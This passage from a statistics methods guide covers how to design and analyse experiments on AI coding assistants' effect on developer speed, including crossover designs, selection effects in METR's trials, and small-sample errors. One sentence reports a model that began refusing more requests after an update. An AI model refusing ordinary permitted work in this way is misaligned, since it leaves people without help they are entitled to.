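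A small pilot can't reliably estimate *r*. In simulations by Kitchenham and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.25, almost a quarter of ten-person samples gave a negative estimate. It is safer to plan with a low value, since a higher one would only help.

This design cuts the number of participants by almost two-thirds but the amount of paid work by only a quarter, because each of the 151 participants completes two tasks. That makes 302 sessions, compared with 404 in the two-group study. The design is still valuable when suitable developers are hard to find.

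What researchers measure matters as much as the design. White and colleagues had only 20 students, who each read programs with and without AI. By the usual calculation for comparing two conditions, they could reliably detect an effect of about *d* = 0.66, measured in standard deviations of the individual differences. In the task-time example, with *r* at 0.25, that would be a time saving of almost half. But their main outcome was reaction time, and each student provided about 400 reactions. A simulation based on their statistical model showed that they could reliably detect a change as small as 5.9%.

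### Practice, fatigue and carry-over

Other factors besides practice and fatigue can distort a comparison between two sessions. Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016) point out in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* that during a break between sessions, participants may discuss the tasks with someone who is about to do them. Circumstances can change too, for example if one session is just before an exam. The two tasks may also differ in difficulty, even if the researchers tried to match them.

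The remedy is *counterbalancing*, which spreads these influences evenly over both conditions. With two tasks, A and B, researchers randomly assign people to four groups of equal size. In this invented example, task A normally takes 60 minutes and task B takes 90. Practice shortens the second session by 10 minutes, and AI saves 20 minutes.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with AI: 40 minutes | B without AI: 80 minutes |
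| 2 | A without AI: 60 minutes | B with AI: 60 minutes |
| 3 | B with AI: 70 minutes | A without AI: 50 minutes |
| 4 | B without AI: 90 minutes | A with AI: 30 minutes |

Across the four groups, the average is 50 minutes with AI and 70 without it, which gives the correct saving of 20 minutes. AI would have appeared to save nothing if everyone had followed group 2's schedule, and an hour if everyone had followed group 4's.

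Counterbalancing does not remove *carry-over*, in which the effect of one condition persists into the next. Suppose developers who start with AI pick up a useful approach from it and finish their next task 10 minutes faster, even without AI. The second session then takes 70 minutes in group 1 and 40 in group 3. The average without AI falls to 65 minutes, and the estimated saving shrinks from 20 minutes to 15, so the assistant looks less useful because developers learned something from using it.

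Carry-over can also be emotional. Vegas and colleagues discuss an experiment that compared Java and Scala using participants who knew only Java. Those who started with Scala might have got stuck and taken their frustration into the Java session. A developer who has just lost access to an AI assistant could feel similar frustration.

In medical trials, researchers often leave a *washout period* between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body. This doesn't work for software techniques, because participants can't unlearn them. Researchers can at least stop the tool from carrying information from one task to the next. White and colleagues opened a new chat in a private browser window for every task, so the chatbot had no record of earlier ones. They also gave the students a minute's rest between tasks to limit fatigue.

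When carry-over is likely to be large, it is safest to use separate groups and recruit more people. Researchers can also add groups that work twice with AI or twice without it, which helps separate the effects of practice from those of switching. In a simple two-session crossover, researchers can't tell carry-over apart from some other differences between the groups. Medical researchers long tested for carry-over and discarded the later sessions if they found it, but Vegas and colleagues consider such tests unreliable because they can miss carry-over or detect it where there is none.

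Software researchers often ignore carry-over. Of 124 experiments with human participants published between 2012 and 2014, 68 used a crossover design, and none of the 38 papers that Vegas and colleagues assessed dealt with carry-over properly. In eleven of the papers, the researchers also analyzed the data as if the results in the two conditions came from different people, which loses the main advantage of the design.

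Vegas and colleagues' guidelines have helped only a little. A later review, *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024), examined 67 experiments from papers that cited the guidelines. About 36% properly accounted for learning and fatigue, but only about 3% included carry-over in their statistical model. Papers that don't cite the guidelines probably do worse.

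### Adjusting for a forecast

Researchers can also reduce the variation between tasks by predicting how long each will take. If a forecast has a correlation of *ρ* with the actual times, adjusting for it lowers the variance from *σ*² to

*σ*² · (1 − *ρ*²).

Forecasts and actual times in METR's 2025 trial had a correlation of about 0.6. If the logarithms in the two-group example were correlated as strongly, adjusting for forecasts would reduce the variance by 36%. The number of people needed would fall in the same proportion, from 202 per group to about 129. Collecting the forecasts takes little extra work, because participants only have to write down an estimate before they learn whether they may use AI.

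A weak forecast, with a correlation of 0.3, hardly reduces the number of participants needed, and the study still requires 184 people per group. In a laboratory experiment where everyone does the same exercise, a developer's time on a short warm-up task may be a better predictor than a guess.

The gain from a forecast and the gain from a crossover design overlap, so researchers can't multiply them. A developer's forecast already reflects how fast that developer usually works. Becker and colleagues found that after adjusting for the forecasts, differences between developers explained very little of the remaining variation.

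### Many tasks from few developers

METR's trial had 246 tasks but only 16 developers, so whether it is a large or small study depends on the question. How well it can measure AI's effect on those 16 people's work depends on the number of tasks. To draw conclusions about other developers, researchers also need to know how much AI's effect varies from person to person, and 16 people provide limited information about that.

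A simplified formula separates the two sources of uncertainty. If *J* developers complete *M* tasks in total, with half of each developer's tasks in each condition, then

(standard error)² = *τ*²/*J* + 4*σ*²/*M*,

where *τ* is the standard deviation of AI's effect across developers, and *σ* is now the variation in task times that remains after adjusting for forecasts. More tasks shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks only with more developers.

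This invented example uses *τ* = 0.3 and *σ* = 0.6, both in log time. If AI made no difference on average, this value of *τ* would put about two-thirds of developers between a 26% time saving and a 35% slowdown. The last column shows the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% confidence interval.

| Developers | Tasks per developer | Total tasks | Margin of error (log time) |
|---|---|---|---|
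| 16 | 15 | 240 | ±0.21 |
| 16 | 150 | 2,400 | ±0.15 |
| 60 | 4 | 240 | ±0.17 |
| 120 | 2 | 240 | ±0.16 |

Collecting 240 tasks from 120 developers gives almost the same precision as collecting 2,400 tasks from 16. But if the total stays at 240 tasks, going from 60 developers to 120 adds very little precision. Since each new developer has to be found, trained and equipped, about four tasks from each of 60 developers would be a good compromise.

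The main confidence interval in METR's trial treats tasks as the units. Becker and colleagues defend this choice because they randomized individual tasks but did not choose developers at random, instead recruiting them through their own professional networks and by contacting active contributors to popular projects. The interval was somewhat wider when they allowed for a different draw of developers. Individual estimates suggest that AI slowed down 75% of the developers, so the average slowdown doesn't come from one or two unusually slow people, but each estimate is based on few tasks.

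Tasks are a sample, just as participants are. The 2022 trial of GitHub Copilot had 95 participants but only one task, writing a web server. Recruiting another thousand freelancers would have measured the time saved on that task very precisely, but would not have shown whether Copilot helps with fixing a bug in an old payment system. An experiment meant to inform decisions about everyday work needs several kinds of task, even if this leaves fewer results for each one.

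### How large studies usually are

Few experiments approach the numbers in these calculations. Caine examined the papers from CHI 2014, the leading conference on human–computer interaction. Among the 560 studies that reported a sample size, the median was 18 participants, the most common number was 12, and about 70% had fewer than 30. These figures include interviews and usability tests, which don't need large samples, but experiments were small too. Those conducted in person averaged 17 participants when everyone worked in all conditions and 26 when each person worked in only one.

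A two-condition experiment with 17 people who each work in both conditions will usually detect a large effect (power of about 0.87 for *d* = 0.8), but will miss a medium one about half the time (power of 0.49 for *d* = 0.5). Caine gives 0.49 as the power to find a large effect, but *d* = 0.5 is by convention a medium effect.

Software engineering experiments are similar in size. In the review by Frattini and colleagues, the median was 21 participants and the mean was 31, and most participants were students. In the task-time example, with a correlation of 0.25, a crossover experiment with 21 people can reliably detect a time saving of about 45%.

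Low statistical power was a problem in software engineering experiments long before AI assistants. In *A systematic review of statistical power in software engineering experiments*, Dybå, Kampenes and Sjøberg (2006) found that power was well below accepted norms and lower than in the related field of information systems research. They recommended larger samples or better designs, and asked researchers to report effect sizes and confidence intervals along with significance tests.

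Much of this is due to cost. At the $60 per person that Jost and colleagues paid, paying the 404 people in the two-group example would cost $24,240. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, paying them for one two-hour task each would cost $121,200. Caine advises researchers who can't afford the number of participants from a power calculation to report it anyway, along with the number they recruited and the reason for the difference. Readers can then see which effects the study was likely to miss.

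### What small studies do well

Caine points out that each additional participant adds some information to a study, though less and less as the study grows. The belief that a study becomes valid at 30 participants, or at any other number, is what Caine calls the "threshold myth". Reviewers who reject a paper merely because its sample is "too small" should say which of its conclusions the sample can't support. A study of twelve people can support many conclusions, but it can't show that an assistant makes no difference to speed.

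Usability testing is the best-known example. If a problem affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose 30% of developers overlook the message that an agent displays when it needs permission to continue. A test with five people has an 83% chance of revealing this problem, and a test with 12 people is almost certain to. But a 12-person test has only a 46% chance of revealing a problem that affects 5% of developers, so a test that finds no problems doesn't prove that the tool is easy for everyone.

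Small studies are also good for describing how people work. Interviews with 11 developers at BNY Mellon identified concerns that existing productivity measures had missed, whereas researchers can write survey questions only about concerns they already know of. Interviewers often continue until new conversations stop producing new themes, a point called *saturation*, but they can't predict when they will reach it, and it is hard to prove that they have. The results show what occurs but not how often. If none of 12 developers skips the review of AI-written code, the true share of developers who skip it could still be as high as 22%.

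Before any large experiment, researchers should run a pilot to test the tasks and instructions. The first person to try the Gemini experiment took about two and a half hours, so Jost and colleagues removed one of the five subtasks. Three freelancers then tried the shorter version and averaged 108 minutes, close to the researchers' two-hour target. They would have found it much harder to change the task after paying 189 people to complete it.

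"Pilot study" can mean many things. *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"* (2026) observes that some other fields have frameworks and reporting checklists for pilot studies, while research on human–computer interaction rarely defines the term. A reader may therefore be unable to tell whether a "pilot" was a rehearsal or an underpowered experiment renamed after a disappointing result.

A pilot is a poor way to estimate how large the main study should be. If the log task times of ten pilot participants have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.55 to 1.46. Detecting a 20% time saving could then take from about 95 to 670 people per group. An earlier large study with similar tasks gives a more reliable estimate. If none exists, researchers should plan for more variation than the pilot showed.

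## Recruiting when developers will not work without AI

Many developers now refuse to do some or all of their work without AI, so the developers and tasks that AI affects most may never enter a study. This causes a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Developers can cause one by declining to join, holding back certain tasks or leaving some unfinished. A bigger sample doesn't correct the distortion, and random assignment balances the two conditions only among the tasks that developers submit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selection and dropout, along with control groups that secretly use AI, among the problems that can undermine even a randomized trial.

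### METR's second experiment

METR ran into these problems when it repeated its 2025 trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new experiment, which began in August 2025. It had 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. As before, developers chose tasks from their own projects and described each one before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. But METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

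| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither estimate from the second experiment is statistically significant. The gap between returning and new developers is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The change from 19% more time to 18% less is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so chance is a less likely explanation. However, six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second estimate, and the tasks and pay changed along with the tools.

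METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect has grown, mainly because some developers stayed out of the study and others left out tasks. An increasing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose. One developer from the first trial wanted to help again but was torn, saying, "I really like using AI!" Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and another avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

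### How missing tasks shrink the speedup

A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 10 minutes on six and 60 minutes on the other four, so the average with AI is 70 minutes. The developer dreads doing those four without AI and withholds some or all of them from the study.

| Tasks submitted | Average without AI | Average with AI | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
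| All ten | 100 minutes | 70 minutes | 30% |
| Six ordinary tasks and one that suits AI | 100 minutes | 83 minutes | 17% |
| Six ordinary tasks | 100 minutes | 90 minutes | 10% |

The coin flips are fair in every row. Collecting more tasks in the same way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove its bias. Adjusting for forecasts doesn't help either, because the missing tasks appear in neither condition.

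If the developers who save the most time with AI refuse to join a trial, the trial will underestimate the average saving. For example, if one developer in four would save 60% on every task and the rest would save 30% on average, the overall average is 37.5%. A trial without the first group would show a saving of at most 30%, and less if the other developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most.

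Unfinished tasks can even reverse the result. Some of METR's participants were less likely to complete a task when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Suppose AI cuts the time each task takes by a third, and a quarter of the tasks take 240 minutes without it while the rest take 60. The average time is 105 minutes without AI and 70 with it. If developers abandon the long tasks whenever they can't use AI, the average without AI drops to 60 minutes, and AI appears to slow developers down by 17%. Adjusting for developers' time forecasts corrects this if they foresaw which tasks would be long, but not if the tasks turned out unexpectedly hard.

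### Is the true speedup larger?

METR (2026) considers its estimates a likely lower bound, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones with the highest expected gains. This argument works only if expected gains reasonably predict real ones. In the first trial, developers were badly wrong about the average effect, but the tasks on which they expected AI to help most showed no slowdown. This result gives METR's view some support, though the groups were small.

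METR also thinks the bias is limited, since selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. But excluding a few tasks can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer leaves the tenth task out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

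Other influences could push the estimate in the opposite direction. Developers who have relied on agents for a year may be out of practice at working alone. If so, they would work more slowly without AI in a trial than they did before adopting it, which would make the speedup from AI look larger. METR's participants also reported differences in code quality, documentation and tests between the conditions. METR judged these problems less serious than selection, and the true speedup seems more likely to be above the estimate than below it, though the experiment can't be used to estimate by how much.

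It is also unclear how much of the selection was due to pay. METR attributes the reluctance primarily to rising expectations of AI, but pay fell by two-thirds between the two studies. Researchers could separate the two influences by randomly assigning developers different pay rates, then comparing who joins and which tasks they submit.

### A reanalysis of the data

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used data published by METR to examine how AI's effect varied. Across the whole sample, tasks took 6% less time with AI allowed. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others.

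This pattern fits METR's argument, but it's weak evidence. TFD aimed to estimate effects without measuring their uncertainty, and chose a one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because higher thresholds gave larger differences. The threshold also separates long tasks from short ones, since nobody expects to save an hour on a 50-minute task.

In a second model, which allowed AI's effect to differ between developers, the average saving was 7% and the highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. The highest of several dozen noisy estimates tends to be too high, although this kind of model reduces that bias by pulling each estimate toward the average.

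TFD also roughly estimates how much of the saving selection might have hidden. It assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, that the saving is 7 percentage points higher on the missing tasks (the difference between 12% and 5%), and that the missing developers resemble the one with the 25% saving. The developers who took part would then save about 6% on the tasks they submitted and 13% on the others, an average of about 10%. The missing developers would save about 25% and 32%, an average of about 29%. The two groups together average about 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports.

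TFD uses values that favor a large speedup and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. Assuming that half the tasks are missing is generous, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back at least some tasks, not the share of tasks held back. But the calculation leaves out any savings larger than those in the data, such as the 90% that one developer expected on a 20-hour task. The missing data could therefore hide a speedup of more or less than 20%.

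### Higher pay and shorter sessions

METR is considering higher pay together with shorter, more intense experiments. If tasks take two hours on average, as in the first trial, 800 of them would cost about $80,000 at the new rate and $240,000 at the old one. The higher rate might persuade more developers to join and to submit tasks they would rather give to an agent. But developers who are paid well to do such tasks by hand may work more carefully or patiently than usual, and the trial would then no longer measure their ordinary habits.

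Developers may also agree to give up AI for two days when they wouldn't for two months. And the AI model is less likely to change partway through a short study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI in software and other fields. One had noticed that a model began refusing more requests after an update, although its name had stayed the same. But a short study can't measure how people improve with an assistant over months, or what happens to their code later.

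Supervised sessions also make it easier to enforce the rules. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites, and letting people admit afterwards, without penalty, that they had used AI. Researchers can then exclude the rule-breakers, but this creates a new selection effect if the rule-breakers are the people who benefit most from AI. Keeping everyone in their assigned group avoids that problem but dilutes the measured effect. If AI saves 20 minutes and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the difference between the groups is only 15 minutes. The trial then measures the effect of allowing AI, as METR's first trial did.

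Researchers can reduce refusals by concealing that a study is about AI, as Jost and colleagues did in the Gemini experiment. Participants can still quit or cheat once they learn that they can't use AI.

### Fixed tasks and separate groups

If researchers choose the tasks, developers can't withhold any from the study, but they can still refuse to join or quit halfway. Fixed tasks also don't measure how AI helps developers with code they already know, or how it changes what they choose to work on. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before AI, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. An experiment with fixed tasks measures the speedup on the researchers' list, which may match neither the old mix of tasks nor the new one.

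Another option is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then don't have to worry that random assignment will make a particular task painful. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, because those in the control group have to give up AI completely. The results would apply only to developers willing to risk being assigned to that group.

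Like other between-participant designs, this one has less statistical power than a design in which each developer works both with and without AI. Suppose developers' average log times have a standard deviation of 0.4, even after adjusting for forecasts. By the formula for two groups, a study of 57 developers would have 80% power only if AI saved about 26% of their time or more. Researchers also couldn't estimate how much AI's effect varies from person to person, since nobody would work in both conditions.

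### Comparing one assistant with another

Developers have less reason to refuse a trial in which everyone gets AI. METR tried this in a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an existing AI model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of

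8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8 times.

If researchers measure the result after a fixed amount of working time, nobody has to finish the task. But the speedup depends on how quickly progress slows. If most of the improvement comes in the first few hours, a slightly better model may reach the older model's final result much sooner, even if the two end up almost equal after eight hours. Researchers should therefore also report the difference in final results.

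The pilot doesn't measure how much Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 helps compared with no AI. If an earlier trial had found that Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, multiplying that by the pilot's result would suggest that Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast. This is valid only if both trials used similar people and tasks, and the earlier trial would still need a group without AI.

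Finishing an assigned task faster also may not mean that developers get more done in their jobs. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) criticizes experiments with assigned tasks for this reason. It instead compared models in developers' actual work and found that those with higher scores did not get more work done.

"No AI" is a vague condition. Paskov and colleagues found that some trials restrict the control group to web search or other tools without AI, while others provide human experts or alternative software. One person they interviewed noted that programmers already had automatic completion before Copilot. Researchers should therefore state exactly what the control group may use, including whether it may read AI-written answers in search results.

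Some researchers have tried to do without a control group. In July 2026, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line was as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The estimate also has the usual weakness of line counts.

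### Encouragement instead of a ban

In an *encouragement design*, nobody has to give up AI. Researchers randomly choose some developers to receive a free subscription, training or reminders, and everyone decides for themselves whether to use AI. The effect of using it is then

effect of use = difference in average outcome / difference in the share using AI.

Suppose developers use AI on 80% of their tasks when encouraged to and on 50% otherwise, and the encouraged group takes 6 minutes less per task on average. Encouragement led developers to use AI on another 30% of tasks, so AI saved an average of 6/0.30 = 20 minutes on each of those.

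This calculation is correct only if the encouragement affects time solely through AI use. A training course that also teaches better testing would violate that assumption. The encouragement also must not make anyone less likely to use AI. Even then, the result covers only the tasks on which encouragement changed whether the developer used AI. It leaves out developers who would use AI anyway, including the enthusiasts METR had trouble recruiting.

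Encouragement also becomes impractical once nearly everyone uses AI. Dividing by 0.30 makes the standard error about 3.3 times as large, so the study needs about 11 times as many people as one in which everyone follows their assignment. If encouragement raised use only from 90% to 95%, the study would need 400 times as many. Researchers could instead pay randomly chosen developers to avoid AI for a day. This would probably change more people's behavior, but the result would apply only to developers whom the payment persuaded.

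Companies can create a similar comparison when they introduce a new assistant in stages. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considers this an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give everyone a tool at once anyway. If a company randomly chooses which teams get the assistant first, the teams still waiting serve as a control group, and nobody loses a tool they already have. Without random assignment, researchers can use difference-in-differences, as Chen and Stratton (2026) do in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which covers 718 companies. A staged introduction measures only what the new assistant adds to the tools people already use, and only until the last team gets it.

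## Analysing results from a few dozen participants

In a study with a few dozen developers, a statistically significant effect does not prove that the assistant has a large benefit, and a non-significant effect does not prove that it makes no difference.

### Why significant results are too large

Suppose an assistant has a true effect of *d* = 0.3, and researchers compare 12 people who use it with 12 who don't. If the logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier examples, this is a time saving of about 21%. The standard error of the estimated *d* is √(2/12) = 0.41, so an estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 0.41 = 0.80. Any significant estimate is therefore at least

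0.80 / 0.3 ≈ 2.7

times too large. The researchers would report a saving of 47% or more, although the true one is 21%. The power is about 11%, so if 100 teams ran this study, about 89 would find nothing significant and the other 11 would all get the size of the effect badly wrong.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a magnitude error. They measure it with the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. For a true *d* of 0.3, the ratio falls as the groups grow:

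| People per group | Power | Smallest significant estimate of *d* | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 0.80 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19% | 0.55 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 32% | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 56% | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| 175 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.1 |

A significant estimate can also point in the wrong direction, which Gelman and Carlin call a sign error. If *D* is the true effect, *s* the standard error and Φ(*x*) the share of a normal distribution below *x*, then

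sign error rate = Φ(−1.96 − *D*/*s*) / power.

With 12 people per group, the chance that a statistically significant result has the wrong sign is 0.0035/0.114, or about 3%. Exaggeration of the effect size starts to be a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%.

A large sample doesn't prevent these errors if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Other research on births suggests a true difference well below one point. Even if it were a full point, 19% of significant results from a survey of that size would have the wrong sign, and the average significant result would be eight times too large.

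The calculation needs an estimate of the true effect from outside the study. Using the study's own result is circular, because a significant estimate from a small study is always large and so makes the study look powerful enough. Published estimates from other small studies have the same problem, so it is best to try several plausible values, such as time savings of 10%, 20% and 40% for an AI assistant.

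Some statisticians would rather teach alternatives to Type S and Type M error calculations. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Lakens and colleagues, recommends reporting the smallest estimate that could have been significant (0.80 in the example) or correcting the estimate for the bias. On the blog page Lakens (2025), *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Gelman replies that he seldom uses the error calculations himself because he seldom selects results by their significance, but he still recommends them to others. For someone reading a small study, the smallest significant estimate is a more convenient warning because it doesn't require guessing the true effect.

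### What a non-significant result leaves open

If the two groups of 12 had the same average, the 95% confidence interval for *d* would run from −0.80 to +0.80. This corresponds to task times from 47% shorter to 90% longer. Borg and colleagues' maintainability experiment was larger, but its non-significant result did not rule out effects that would matter to a company either.

In METR's second experiment, the interval for returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more. This range includes zero, but the data fit a saving of one third about as well as they fit no change.

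Researchers who want to show that an assistant makes no important difference need an *equivalence test*. They first set an upper and a lower limit between which an effect would be too small to matter, then test whether the true effect lies between them. In the usual version, with a 5% error rate, they check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits.

For the new developers in METR's second experiment, the published 95% interval of −15% to +9% implies a 90% interval of roughly −13% to +7%. A company that ignored any change below 15% could call that equivalence, while one that cared about a 10% change could not. Either conclusion applies only to the tasks that developers submitted, and METR believes AI saved more time on the missing tasks. The company also has to set its limits before seeing the interval, because otherwise it could choose limits that fit the result.

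Equivalence tests are rarely much use with 12 people per group. Even with identical averages, the test could rule out only savings larger than about 42%.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* also recommends the reverse procedure, testing whether an effect is larger than a chosen minimum instead of just different from zero. METR's 2025 trial found a slowdown with an interval from 2% to 39%. That interval excludes zero but includes a slowdown of 3%, which few companies would notice.

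The same interval is very far from the 20% saving that developers believed they had achieved. METR (2025) explains that it considered emphasizing this overestimate instead of the slowdown because the evidence for the overestimate was stronger. It kept the slowdown in the headline because it was confident in the measurement.

### Testing 15 features with 36 people

In *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT*, Hyun, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that make people more productive with a chatbot. They recruited 36 students and professionals through Upwork and gave each of them 70 minutes to produce Python code with ChatGPT models that are now old. Twelve people solved short programming puzzles, and 24 worked on a larger project with several interdependent parts. Participants could write code by hand only after three failed requests to the chatbot. The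 researchers measured productivity as the share of tests that the code passed in the allotted time.

Each person also had to follow one of four prompting patterns. *Few-Shot* prompts contain worked examples. *Reflection* makes the chatbot explain its reasoning, *Alternative Approaches* makes it propose several solutions, and *Cognitive Verifier* makes it break the question into smaller ones.

The analysis covered 15 features, including the prompting pattern, age, programming experience, the version of ChatGPT and how people divided their time. Testing that many features makes false alarms likely. If none of them matters and the tests are independent, each has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

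1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests, a *p*-value has to be below 0.05/15 = 0.0033, which makes real effects much harder to detect in a study that already has little power.

Hyun and colleagues instead screened the features in three steps. They began with an *elastic net*, a regression that shrinks coefficients by penalizing their size and sets weak ones to zero. For the remaining features, they calculated confidence intervals and *p*-values with a *debiased lasso*, which corrects for this shrinkage. Finally, they repeated the selection on 200 *bootstrap* samples, each made by drawing participants at random so that some appear several times and others not at all. A feature selected because of only one or two people will often not be selected in these samples.

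| Feature | Coefficient (95% interval) | *p*-value | Share of resamples that selected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-Shot prompting | +0.061 (+0.024 to +0.098) | 0.002 | 91% |
| More time on fixing code, less on the first version | +0.036 (+0.007 to +0.064) | 0.014 | 92% |
| Experience with algorithm problems | −0.030 (−0.061 to −0.004) | 0.028 | 88% |
| Paid version of ChatGPT | +0.018 (−0.011 to +0.043) | 0.19 | 47% |
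| The other 11 features | 0 | none | under 40% |

Only Few-Shot prompting would pass the Bonferroni threshold. The correction has to count all 15 features, including the 11 that the screening removed, because any of them could have produced a false alarm.

High selection rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same 36 people and a coincidence in that group will turn up in most of the resamples. The 15 features don't include the type of task, although people passed nearly all the tests on the puzzles and at most 53% on the project. If the model didn't account for task type in some other way, a feature more common among the people with puzzles could look helpful only because the puzzles were easier.

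The result for time is hard to interpret causally. Everyone had 70 minutes, so people who quickly got a decent first version had more time left to fix it. A good start may therefore explain both the longer time spent on fixes and the good result.

Hyun and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and treat the three leading features as candidates for closer inspection. They calculate that comparing 18 people with 18 others would mainly detect effects of about *d* = 0.96, and comparing nine with nine would mainly detect effects of about *d* = 1.41. Their summary is less cautious. It lists how people assembled information for their prompts as one of the three most consistent features, in place of experience with algorithm problems. However, the screening removed 11 features, including all four that described how people assembled this information. The support for listing it comes from the researchers'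 reading of chat logs and screen recordings.

Too many predictors can also make a model fit far too well. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) surveyed 29 developers for *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, and surveyed 11 of them again a year later. They fitted eight regressions with five personality traits each, giving 40 coefficients. About two of these would be significant by chance alone, and they found six. One of the second-wave models explained 93% of the variation in how positively people felt about using AI privately, but with 11 people, five columns of random numbers would explain 50% on average.

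More agreeable developers reported more negative experiences at work in the first survey and more positive ones in the second. More extraverted developers reported better private experiences both times. But the same 11 people were in both surveys, so the second survey doesn't independently confirm the first. Wittig and colleagues warn that their sample may have inflated the fit, and they present the results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

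In his reply to Lakens, Gelman suggests multilevel models as another way to handle many comparisons. These models pull the noisiest estimates furthest toward the average, so a striking result from four or five people is less likely to stand out.

### Several tasks from the same person

Five tasks from one developer contain less information than one task from each of five developers, because someone who is fast on one task tends to be fast on the next. If each person does *m* tasks and any two of a person's results have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* results are worth only about

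*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose 12 people work with AI, 12 others work without it, and everyone does five tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, the 120 results are worth 120/3 = 40. An analysis that treats them as 120 separate people makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and will report far too many significant effects.

When each developer works both with and without AI, differences in their usual speed largely cancel out. But AI may help some developers and hinder others, and the analysis has to allow for that too. A *mixed model* does this by giving each developer a personal baseline and a personal effect of AI:

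log *Tᵢⱼ* = *α* + *uᵢ* + (*β* + *vᵢ*) · AI*ᵢⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*.

*Tᵢⱼ* is the time developer *i* took on task *j*, *uᵢ* is how much slower or faster than average developer *i* usually is, and *vᵢ* is how far AI's effect on developer *i* differs from its average effect, *β*. CMU Statistics' *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a teaching exercise based on METR's 2025 trial, suggests this kind of model because the 246 tasks came from only 16 developers.

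Researchers can instead use *clustered standard errors*. They keep their ordinary regression but, when calculating its uncertainty, treat each developer's tasks as a group whose results may be related. The basic version tends to understate the uncertainty when there are only a dozen or two groups, so statisticians have developed corrections for small numbers of groups.

Becker and colleagues compared several of these methods on the 2025 trial. Their main confidence interval allows some tasks to vary more than others but treats all 246 as independent. Clustering by developer gave similar results, with or without small-sample corrections. They also tried a *two-stage bootstrap*, which draws 16 developers at random from the original 16, allowing repeats, then draws tasks at random from each of them and reruns the regression. After many rounds, the spread of the estimates indicates how much the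 result depends on which developers and tasks were in the trial.

The two-stage bootstrap gave a somewhat wider interval. The main interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%, so a slightly wider one could include zero. The evidence that AI slowed developers down at all is therefore more sensitive to the choice of method than the evidence against the 20% time saving they believed they got.

### Outliers and subgroups

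In a group of 12, one person whose result is three standard deviations from the rest moves the group's average by about a quarter of a standard deviation, almost as much as the entire true effect in the opening example. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with each participant left out in turn. They should report it if the conclusion disappears when any one person is left out.

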